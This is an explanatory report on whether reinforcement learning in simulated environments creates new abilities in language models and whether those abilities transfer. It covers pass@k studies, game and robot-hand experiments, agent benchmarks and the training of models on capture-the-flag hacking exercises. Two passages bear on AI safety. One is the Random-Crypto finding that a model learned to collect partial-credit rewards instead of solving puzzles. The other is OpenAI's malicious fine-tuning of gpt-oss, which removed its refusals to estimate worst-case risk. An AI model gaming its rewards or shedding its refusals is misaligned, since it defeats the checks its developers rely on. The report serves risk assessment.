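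Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check for lucky guesses. On an easier set of mathematics problems, they examined those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing easily guessed problems, they found sound solutions for 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6. Luck is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a wrong program rarely passes every test. Guessing probably accounts for some, but not all, of the base models' advantage at large k.

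A model can also learn to solve new problems without its average score rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. The paper also tested restricting updates to problems with a given number of successes in 8 rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. A model that fails a problem 8 times may still solve it in a later group of rollouts, which is presumably where the learning signal came from. On this account, pass@256 falls partly because the model trains too much on problems it can already solve. The late losses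 in Yue and colleagues' figures fit this explanation well.

Long tasks cause a deeper difficulty because success becomes exponentially rarer as the number of steps grows, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "multiplicative barrier". Suppose a job takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. It finishes about one job in 44,000, and its pass@256 is 0.6%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model finishes about one job in five. By the usual test it has gained an ability, even though it could already do each step. The same improvement would count as sharpening on a three-step job, because the base model already succeeds about a third of the time.

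The answer therefore depends partly on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomical number of attempts even random text would contain a correct solution, and they chose values of k that are feasible for researchers. The feasible number may be far lower for a person using the model. If an attempt at a software project takes hours, a success that needs thousands of attempts is of no practical use. The person also needs a way to recognize the correct result, because pass@k counts a success even if nobody could pick it out from the failures.

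### Experiments that control what the base model knew

RL can create an ability that wasn't there before. The most famous example, according to Yuan, Chen and colleagues in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, is DeepMind's AlphaZero. It began by playing random moves in a simulated game, learned from the results of games against itself, and eventually beat human experts at Go. It had no base model trained on human games to supply the strategies, and a random player wouldn't beat an expert in any practical number of attempts.

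Yue and colleagues emphasize that language models choose from vastly more possible outputs than AlphaZero and start from pretraining, which makes sensible answers likely enough for RL to find something to reward. Pretraining may also limit them, because most outputs that depart far from what the model learned are nonsense and score zero. In self-play, one player wins even when both play badly, so AlphaZero still has something to learn from, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of 8 failed bug fixes. AlphaZero shows that RL in a simulator can produce new abilities, but not that the RL used on language models does.

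To test that, researchers need to know what the model could do beforehand, which is impossible when it was trained on much of the internet. Yuan and colleagues (2025) therefore invented functions that transform strings of text. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the output of each function separately, then used RL on problems that applied two functions in succession. The model's success rate rose from almost zero to about 30% on three-function problems, which were not in its training, and reached about 15% on four-function problems. Supervised training on correct solutions to the same two-function problems did not have this effect, and neither did RL on single functions. The model had learned to combine skills, and that ability carried over to a different task whose individual skills it already had.

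Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k studies found no new abilities because they tested models on problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts. That objection is fair for MATH-500, where pass@256 started at 96% and had little room to improve. It explains less about the competition problems, where Yue and colleagues' base model started at 69% and RL still didn't raise the score.

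Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) tried to find out when each side is right in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They kept the pretraining fixed and varied the difficulty of the problems used for RL. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

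On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL sharpened the model's existing abilities, raising pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of how hard the training problems were. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard brought no such gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities when it trains on tasks at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails on a single attempt but succeeds given many. Environment builders ask for tasks with a pass rate of a few per cent, which falls in this region.

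Pretraining still mattered a great deal. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of arithmetic in a different story and varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple two-operation examples of it. RL on the new story failed with none or 0.1%, but with 1% it enabled the model to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that story. The experiment is also relevant to the dispute over OpenAI's base model. For the same computing budget, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, so it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to RL.

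Zhang and colleagues convincingly reconcile the two camps for their own models, but those models have 100 million parameters and have seen only arithmetic, so they are very different from frontier models. Zhang and colleagues also cite ProRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in May 2025, as evidence that RL brings gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly, and this fits the same pattern.

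### The dispute in 2026

Later work has moved the argument towards composition, the ability to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. When the model's supervised training had included some two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts produced large gains. Without the two-part chains, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. These results conflict with some of Yuan and colleagues' findings, a tension the paper acknowledges.

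The results may differ because one model faced a larger jump in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, the shortest possible combination. The model in *Select and Improve* trained directly on problems with three or more parts, and if it had never learned to chain problems, it probably had too few successes to reinforce. Neither paper tests this explanation, though it would fit Zhang and colleagues' idea of an edge of competence.

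Ma and Anand (2026) are more pessimistic in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They used larger models, up to Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, on a controlled programming task. A handful of supervised examples that the models couldn't solve by a shortcut was enough to teach them composition. RL maintained this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the sharpening view, finding that RL changed which outputs a model produced but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

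The skills that training tasks require seem to matter more than the amount of RL. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematics skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but that models usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. An environment where a model has to find a file, edit it and run the tests gives it this combined practice.

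These studies don't settle whether RL adds new abilities to frontier models. Zhang and colleagues' strongest evidence that RL can add abilities comes from tiny models, and Yue and colleagues' evidence against it comes from short RL runs on models of at most 32 billion parameters. Developers rarely publish such comparisons for their leading models. The most defensible reading is that RL can combine skills a model already has into longer or harder ones, provided the model sometimes succeeds during training, and that much of the RL in published studies has done less than that.

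### What the distinction changes

Suppose RL raises a model's success rate at breaking into a certain kind of computer system from 1% to 90%. Before training, an attacker with 256 attempts and a way of telling which one worked already had a 92% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who gets only one attempt before the defenders notice now has a 90% chance instead of 1%, so the model is more dangerous in circulation whether the training created the ability or brought it out.

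The distinction matters more for prediction. Evaluators who measure risk by sampling the base model hundreds of times, or by fine-tuning it lightly, would probably notice an ability that shows up in 1% of attempts. Sampling wouldn't reveal the 30-step job, because 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Evaluators would have to measure each step separately and estimate how often the whole job would succeed if the steps became more reliable. They would still miss cases where the model can't combine the steps until RL trains it to.

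The answer also affects where a developer might try to prevent a dangerous ability. If RL needs pieces from pretraining, removing the relevant text could help. But Zhang and colleagues' models needed only about 1% of their pretraining examples to come from the new setting. If something similar is true of large models, a filter that misses a small amount of text might leave enough for RL to build on.

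## Whether gains made in simulation carry over to new tasks

A model that gets better at fixing bugs in a sandbox may be no better at fixing them for a company that uses it. The company's tasks differ from the ones the model practised on (a task gap), and its computers and customers differ from the simulated ones (what roboticists call the reality gap). A gain made in training matters outside the lab only if it carries over despite both differences.

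The task gap can be narrow or wide. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay with moving from shopping to mathematics, and points out that much of the evidence that RL generalizes comes from narrow moves like the first. The reality gap is whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong, such as friction in a robot's joints or a customer's impatience. A robot crosses only the reality gap if it practises one job in simulation and then does that job on a real workbench, and a game-playing program crosses only the task gap if it handles new levels in the same simulator.

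### Why varied environments help

Suppose a simulated shop always lists the cheapest item first, and the task is to buy the cheapest kettle. Clicking the first result always succeeds, while comparing prices succeeds 80% of the time because the model sometimes misreads one. RL reinforces whatever scores best, so training in this shop teaches the model to click the first result.

Now suppose the model trains in N shops and only one of them sorts by price. Ignoring lucky hits, clicking the first result succeeds 1/N of the time, which is 50% with two shops and 10% with ten. Comparing prices still succeeds 80% of the time, so training favours the method that also works in shops the model has never seen.

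But a model could memorize where to click in each of the ten shops, and ruling that out requires more shops than it can memorize. Variety also removes only the quirks that differ between shops. If no simulated shop ever runs out of stock, a model can train in a thousand of them and never learn what to do when an item is out of stock.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) formally distinguishes adding tasks from adding environments. If the environment is a shop, training on more tasks in one shop, E₀, improves the model's expected score there, V(E₀), while training across shops improves the average of V(E) over all the shops it might encounter. These goals can diverge whenever shops differ in ways that affect the score. This follows from the definitions, but measuring the size of the difference takes experiments.

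### CoinRun and Procgen

The cleanest measurements come from video games. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and scores only by reaching a coin at the far right. Software generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The team trained neural networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, then tested them on levels not used in training.

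| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Every network trained for 256 million steps, so the one with 16,000 levels practised each level far less than the one with 100. It still solved 31 percentage points more of the new levels. Since the amount of training was the same, the gain must have come from the greater variety of levels. Scores on the training levels hardly changed, so the gain was not visible in them.

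The number of training levels needed depends on the network and the game. A smaller network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000. In a maze game, the larger network with added memory needed about 128,000 training mazes to do as well on new mazes as on those it had trained on.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found that networks had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in performance between old and new levels. The team also trained networks on levels in a fixed order, which is roughly how programs train on the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment. Each attempt began at level one and ended at the first failure. The networks became competent at the first several levels, but when the team shuffled the order,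 it found that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These experiments tested transfer only between similar tasks. The new levels came from the same generator and had the same controls and goal. The networks also started from scratch, whereas a language model begins RL already trained on a great deal of text about shops, mazes and software, so the 10,000 levels shouldn't be used to estimate how many environments a language model needs.

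### OpenAI's robot hand

Robotics researchers have varied their simulations to bridge the "reality gap" between simulation and the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision system on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, a technique known as domain randomization. They reasoned that if a simulator varies enough, the real world may look like one more variation. The system located real objects to within 1.5 cm without training on any real images.

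In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a controller for a five-fingered robot hand in simulations with varied physical properties. Their training program started with one simulation calibrated to the real robot. It then repeatedly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and measured how well the simulated hand performed. The program widened the range if the hand did well and narrowed it if the hand did badly. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

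The best test of the method used an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. The team trained one control network with hand-chosen randomization ranges and another with the wider ranges set automatically. Both trained for just under 14 days with the same settings. Each trial ended after 50 consecutive successes, a dropped block or a timeout.

| Randomization | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
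| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |

An evaluator who looked only at simulator results would have picked the wrong network. The real-hand averages are rough because each comes from 10 trials (13.3 has a standard error of 3.6), but the difference is large. The contrast was even starker for the vision system. Without randomization, it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

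For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the network controlled the fingers that carried them out. The researchers tested a difficult scramble that takes 43 successful moves, counting both face rotations and flips of the whole cube. Their best network completed it in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. Those trials used a cube with sensors inside that reported how far each face had turned. When the system estimated this from camera images instead, it never completed the scramble and got halfway in 2 of 10 trials.

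Variety was only one cause of that success. The best network trained for months, on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, while the team kept improving the simulation and changing the network's design. In a matched comparison lasting 14 days, automatic randomization raised the average number of moves on the cube from 1.8 to 3.8, and neither network got halfway in any trial. The block experiment is therefore better evidence for randomization, while the cube result shows what randomization achieved when combined with a lot of computing and engineering.

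Besides teaching the network to ignore quirks, variety also seems to have taught it to work out what kind of hand and cube it was dealing with and adjust to them. Akkaya and colleagues found that in simulation, the network's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and that it slowed down again when they wiped its memory partway through a trial. Learning to adjust in this way would not have helped a network trained in only one simulation.

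Real systems also change after training. A network that had averaged 18.8 successes with the block in earlier work averaged 4.0 when the team redeployed it, presumably because they had altered the robot since then.

### Language models trained in a single environment

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence against gains carrying over to new tasks in language models. Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were a simulated web shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), item crafting in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a small grid world (BabyAI). The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100, with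 the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

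On average, the larger model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others. Gains carried over much better between tasks within the same environment. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones by 60 points.

The exceptions help explain what transfers. Practice on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points because the model had learned to write better search queries, which both environments reward. Practice on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by nearly two thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list.

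Adding a second training environment didn't always improve transfer. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but after further training on BabyAI it scored 23.0, below the untrained model's score. So adding environments can make transfer worse if one of them trains behavior that hurts performance on other tasks.

Liu and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments fell as scores in the trained one rose. Xi and colleagues saw small average gains instead, but the two studies used different models and partly different environments. Liu and colleagues had also first given their model some training in the test environments so that it could do something there, which may have left it with more ability there to lose.

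The Meta team also looked for what makes an environment transfer well. The environments that transferred well gave the model a lot of information at each step and required longer plans. Resemblance to the target was not the main factor. Practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, helped more with simulated laboratory work than ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like lab work. Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, but the team then tested the role of information directly by adding irrelevant text to what the model saw during training, and this consistently improved its scores elsewhere. This technique, a form of domain randomization, takes far less work than building a new environment.

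Both studies trained small models in a single environment, where transfer should be poor if it depends on variety in training. Their results are strong evidence that one environment won't produce general skill, but much weaker evidence about what a developer can achieve by training in thousands of environments.

### More environments on the same budget

To test whether variety helps language models, researchers have to increase the number of environments without increasing the amount of training. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) has a suitable design, with 7,680 training samples in every run and 30 of the 200 environments kept out of training.

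*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared two copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. One trained on 20,000 programming problems of a single type, and the other trained on 20,000 programming problems spread over four types. The copy trained on four types did better on two sets of mathematics problems, which neither copy had practised. This is the language-model result closest to CoinRun's, though four types of programming problem offer only modest variety.

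A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. This is compatible with the experiment's result, because the founder was talking about transfer from mathematics to other work, while the experiment measured transfer from programming to mathematics. Transfer needn't be equal in both directions. In Xi and colleagues' table, practice on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, but practice on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.

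The choice of environments may matter as much as their number. *EnvHarness* (2026) gave a model equal numbers of environments from three sources and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The model scored 52.1% with the original benchmark environments and 50.4% with environments generated by *SWE-smith*. It scored higher than both with environments that the paper's method had adapted to the model's current weaknesses. The result may not hold for RL, because the experiment didn't train the model's weights. The system turned experience from the environments into written advice, which the model looked up as needed.

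*EnvFactory* (2026) is less well controlled. Its models got better at making a series of software tool calls as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. But each larger set presumably also contained more tasks, so the improvement could have come from more training. The paper also reports diminishing returns, because the second increase brought a smaller gain than the first. A smaller gain was likely anyway, since the second increase added 10 environments and the first added 25.

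### DeepSeek-V3.2's synthetic environments

Developers' own reports cover much larger training runs, but developers usually change many things at once in these runs. The breakdown in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows that most of the 85,000 prompts used to train the model were unrelated to its roughly 1,800 synthetic environments. The report is often cited as having used all 85,000 prompts with those environments, and its introduction does give the two numbers together.

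| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic |

The 1,827 synthetic environments held only 4,417 tasks, an average of about 2.4 per environment and about 5% of the total. "Real" here means the model used actual search services and coding tools. The search questions were synthetic, and none of the prompts came from people using the model.

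DeepSeek built the synthetic environments with an AI agent. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the web, put it in a database and wrote tools for querying it. It then wrote a task, a program to check the answer and a solution that could use only those tools, and made the task harder in stages. A typical task asks for a three-day itinerary that follows complicated budget rules, which is hard to plan but easy to check. DeepSeek discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts.

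To test whether these tasks taught anything general, DeepSeek trained a pre-RL version of the model on them alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, including τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. According to DeepSeek, the environments and tools in these tests had not appeared in its RL training. An earlier model trained with RL only on code and search did not improve on the same tests.

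This is good evidence that practice in synthetic environments can carry over to unfamiliar tools, but weaker evidence that variety was the reason. The two models did different kinds of task, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether they had the same amount of training. The synthetic tasks also resemble the tests, since both involve calling unfamiliar tools to satisfy a list of conditions. A simpler explanation is that practising tool use made the model better at it.

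The finished model's scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of environments. It scored 80.3% on τ²-bench and 45.9% on MCP-Universe, another of the three tests. By then, the model had also learned from specialist models, and DeepSeek had changed how it keeps track of its reasoning and spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining. Any of these could have contributed to the scores.

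DeepSeek's report also shows how a gain can depend on the harness, the software that carries commands and results between the model and its environment. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 46.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 37.1% without it in the Claude Code harness. In another harness, Terminus, it scored 39.3%, about 7 points below its best in Claude Code. DeepSeek could test it there only with reasoning off, because Terminus passes on command results as if a user had typed them, and the model discards its earlier reasoning whenever it receives a new user message. Scores on SWE-bench Verified varied much less, from 72% to 74% across several harnesses and with reasoning on or off.

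### Simulated customers and real ones

Hardly any of these language-model results come from interactions with real people. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and in DeepSeek's test, one copy of the model asked another copy for help.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, using the same agent throughout. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. The models that rated the agent's work often gave it higher ratings than people did.

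In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as the customers. Simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The scores of the six leading models in DeepSeek's report span 11 points on τ²-bench, so the choice of simulated customer could plausibly reorder such a ranking.

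Both studies are about testing, but their findings also matter for training. An agent that practises on obliging customers who explain everything at the start gets no reward for asking a good question and little practice at calming someone down. Adding more simulated shops won't help if the customers in all of them behave the same way. Varying the customers might, and the robot-hand result suggests that they needn't be realistic as long as they vary widely enough to include people like the real ones. Nobody can confirm that they do using the simulator alone, which is why *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends keeping simulated users for fast comparisons and checking claims about real users with people.

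## What happens when models are trained on hacking exercises

Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises are a standard test of whether a model could break into computer systems, and several teams have also trained models on them. The results of that training are the most direct evidence on whether sandbox practice builds a dangerous ability, because the training and the test require the same kind of skill.

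In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organizers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program, file or website, and the player has to exploit the weakness to read it. People use these exercises to learn security work and to compete. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested language models on them. They gave each model a command line on one virtual machine and put the target on another, connected by a private network. They restored the machines after each attempt so that nothing left from it could help the next.

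### Why a hidden string makes a good grader

The grader compares the string the model submits with the flag and returns 1 or 0, so nobody has to judge the attempt. A random flag is practically impossible to guess, unlike an AIME answer. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of protecting the flag. Some exercises store only a hash of it, a fingerprint that can confirm a correct answer without revealing it. Others generate a new flag each time they run, so a memorized one is useless.

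The grader checks only the flag, so a model that finds it in a published solution scores as well as one that breaks in. The score also doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. In preliminary tests, none of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' models captured the final flag in any of their ten main exercises, though some made progress. The team therefore divided each exercise into checkpoints, and the best of ten models passed 35% of them on average. A price limit excluded the most expensive models. Checkpoint scores could give GRPO something to learn from when every attempt fails, but the team used them only for evaluation.

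### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) present Random-Crypto, a program that generates cryptography puzzles of 50 types, randomizing each puzzle's settings and flag. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and set aside 50 hand-checked ones for testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for about 250 steps. At each step, the model made 8 attempts at each of 4 puzzles, or about 8,000 rollouts in total. It could run Python code up to four times per attempt. The whole training run fitted on one GPU.

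The team used only the easy puzzles for training. A correct flag earned 1 point, but the model could also earn 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. On harder puzzles, the model found the flag so rarely that it learned to earn the smaller rewards instead. Partial credit can therefore train a model to do something other than solve the puzzle.

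The share of unseen puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rose from 35% to 88%, according to the paper's text. Its tables imply a starting score of 10%, the untrained model's score on test puzzles of all difficulties. The 88% covers only easy puzzles, so 35% may be the untrained model's score on those, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gain is large either way, but the trained model was still unreliable. It solved only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of its eight attempts.

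Part of the gain came from learning to use the tools. At first, the model often wrote working code and then made up an answer instead of waiting for the code to run. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80%, mostly in the first 50 steps, and the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30. These quick gains look like elicitation. The share of training attempts that found the flag rose more gradually, from 10% to 30% over the whole run, which may reflect better puzzle-solving. The study didn't test the base model with hundreds of attempts at each puzzle, so its results don't show whether training added an ability or made an existing one more reliable.

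The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, as in CoinRun, so the 88% result is evidence of narrow transfer. Muzsai and colleagues also tested three versions of the model on two outside benchmarks, picoCTF (120 exercises from a teaching site) and AICrypto (135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography). The table gives pass@8, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

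| How the model was trained | Random-Crypto, easy puzzles | picoCTF | AICrypto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without hints | 88% | 8% (+1) | 3% (−1) |
| With hints | 90% | 18% (+11) | 4% (0) |
| With hints, then without | 90% | 18% (+11) | 19% (+15) |

The model that scored 88% barely changed on either outside benchmark. The other two improved more on picoCTF. Of picoCTF's 120 exercises, 95 come with files that the agent couldn't process efficiently. The remaining 25 make up 21% of the set, so a score of 18% may be close to the most this agent could achieve.

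The 15-point gain on AICrypto is less impressive because it may mostly reflect a model that copes better with an unfamiliar answer format. Each question has four to eight options. If only one is correct, random guessing would get at least one right answer in eight attempts on at least 66% of the questions. All three models scored far below that, so many of their answers must have failed for reasons other than a lack of cryptographic knowledge, perhaps because the models had learned to answer with a flag.

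### Training on saved rollouts, with and without a sandbox

CTF-Dojo used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Random-Crypto used RL. Zhuo and colleagues took 658 exercises from an archive run by Arizona State University and used a language model to write the files needed to run each one in a container. Two models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of the exercises. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two successful attempts per exercise, dropped those too long to train on, and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 to reproduce the remaining 486.

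They tested the models on 323 exercises from three benchmarks, after removing three training exercises that overlapped with the tests. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 22.0% to 31.9% on average, which is the gain of 9.9 percentage points in the paper's abstract. (The conference version of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* puts the largest gain at 11.6 points.)

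| Benchmark | Exercises | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

The average gain of 9.9 points amounts to about 32 more exercises solved, half of them at high-school level. On Cybench, the model went from solving the equivalent of 2 exercises to 7, a large relative increase but on few tasks.

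The student scored slightly higher than its teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5% on the same tests. The teachers had hints from published solutions for some of the training exercises, and the student was trained only on their successful attempts, so it learned from work better than the teachers' average.

Zhuo and colleagues also varied details of each container, such as file locations and installed packages, between the teachers' attempts. Over four attempts, this raised the number of exercises Qwen3-Coder solved from 169 to 211. They interpret this as evidence that variety prevents overfitting, but Qwen3-Coder wasn't being trained, so it couldn't overfit during the experiment. It seems more likely that, as they also suggest, some automatically built containers were faulty and a new configuration sometimes happened to work.

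The same lead researchers also tried generating training data without a sandbox. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explained how they had solved past exercises. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the competitor and another played the computer. The second copy had the write-up and the flag, and made up plausible responses to the first copy's commands. It also gave small hints when the first copy got stuck, and few attempts succeeded without them. Zhuo and colleagues kept 9,464 rollouts that reached the correct flag and passed their other checks, then fine-tuned the same Qwen3 models on them.

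| Model | Before training | After 486 sandbox rollouts | After 9,464 simulated rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

A developer doesn't need a sandbox to produce useful training rollouts for hacking exercises. This is evidence against sandboxes being indispensable, at least for supervised training. Anyone trying to limit the spread of this skill by restricting access to training sandboxes would also have to account for thousands of public write-ups.

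The results don't show that a simulated rollout is as useful for training as a real one. Cyber-Zero used 19 times as many rollouts, drawn from a much larger set of exercises, and neither paper compares equal numbers of each kind. CTF-Dojo's performance was still rising as it added rollouts, so a larger collection might have matched Cyber-Zero's results. Sandboxes also contributed indirectly to Cyber-Zero, because the write-ups it used came from people who had broken into working practice systems.

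RL probably depends more on a real sandbox than supervised training does, because the model learns from its own attempts. If the simulated computer wrongly accepts a command that would fail on a real one, training reinforces the mistake. Filtering supervised data against a known solution reduces this problem, but no write-up exists to check a new method against. Both teams still needed working containers to find out whether their models had improved.

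The Cyber-Zero experiments also show that a low score can be misleading. A 7-billion-parameter model from an earlier bug-fixing project scored zero on all three benchmarks, then averaged 16.7% after training on the simulated rollouts. The same training raised a related general-purpose model of the same size from 10.8% to 16.8%. Since the two models ended up with almost the same score, the first model's zero probably had more to do with how it behaved in the test than with what it was capable of.

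### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI trained its model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous in order to measure the risk of releasing it. The model was to be open-weight, meaning that anyone could download it and train it further, so testing only the released version would have missed what an attacker could make of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this approach malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI used its own RL methods to estimate what an attacker could achieve if they had strong technical skills and computing worth millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

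They first used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero. For cybersecurity, they then trained it on 264 CTF exercises in a container with security tools and web access. They blocked sites that contained solutions and did not observe the model using its browser to cheat.

The training exercises came from the collection OpenAI had used to test its earlier model o3 for dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues trained on the high-school, college and uncategorized exercises and reserved the professional ones for the final test. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training. They don't report the trained model's high-school and college scores, because training on those exercises meant they were no longer a valid test for it.

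Training seemed to improve the score on professional exercises slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which, under its policy, a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Wallace and colleagues also tried five cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model has to carry out a sequence of steps across a larger system. No model completed any of them without hints.

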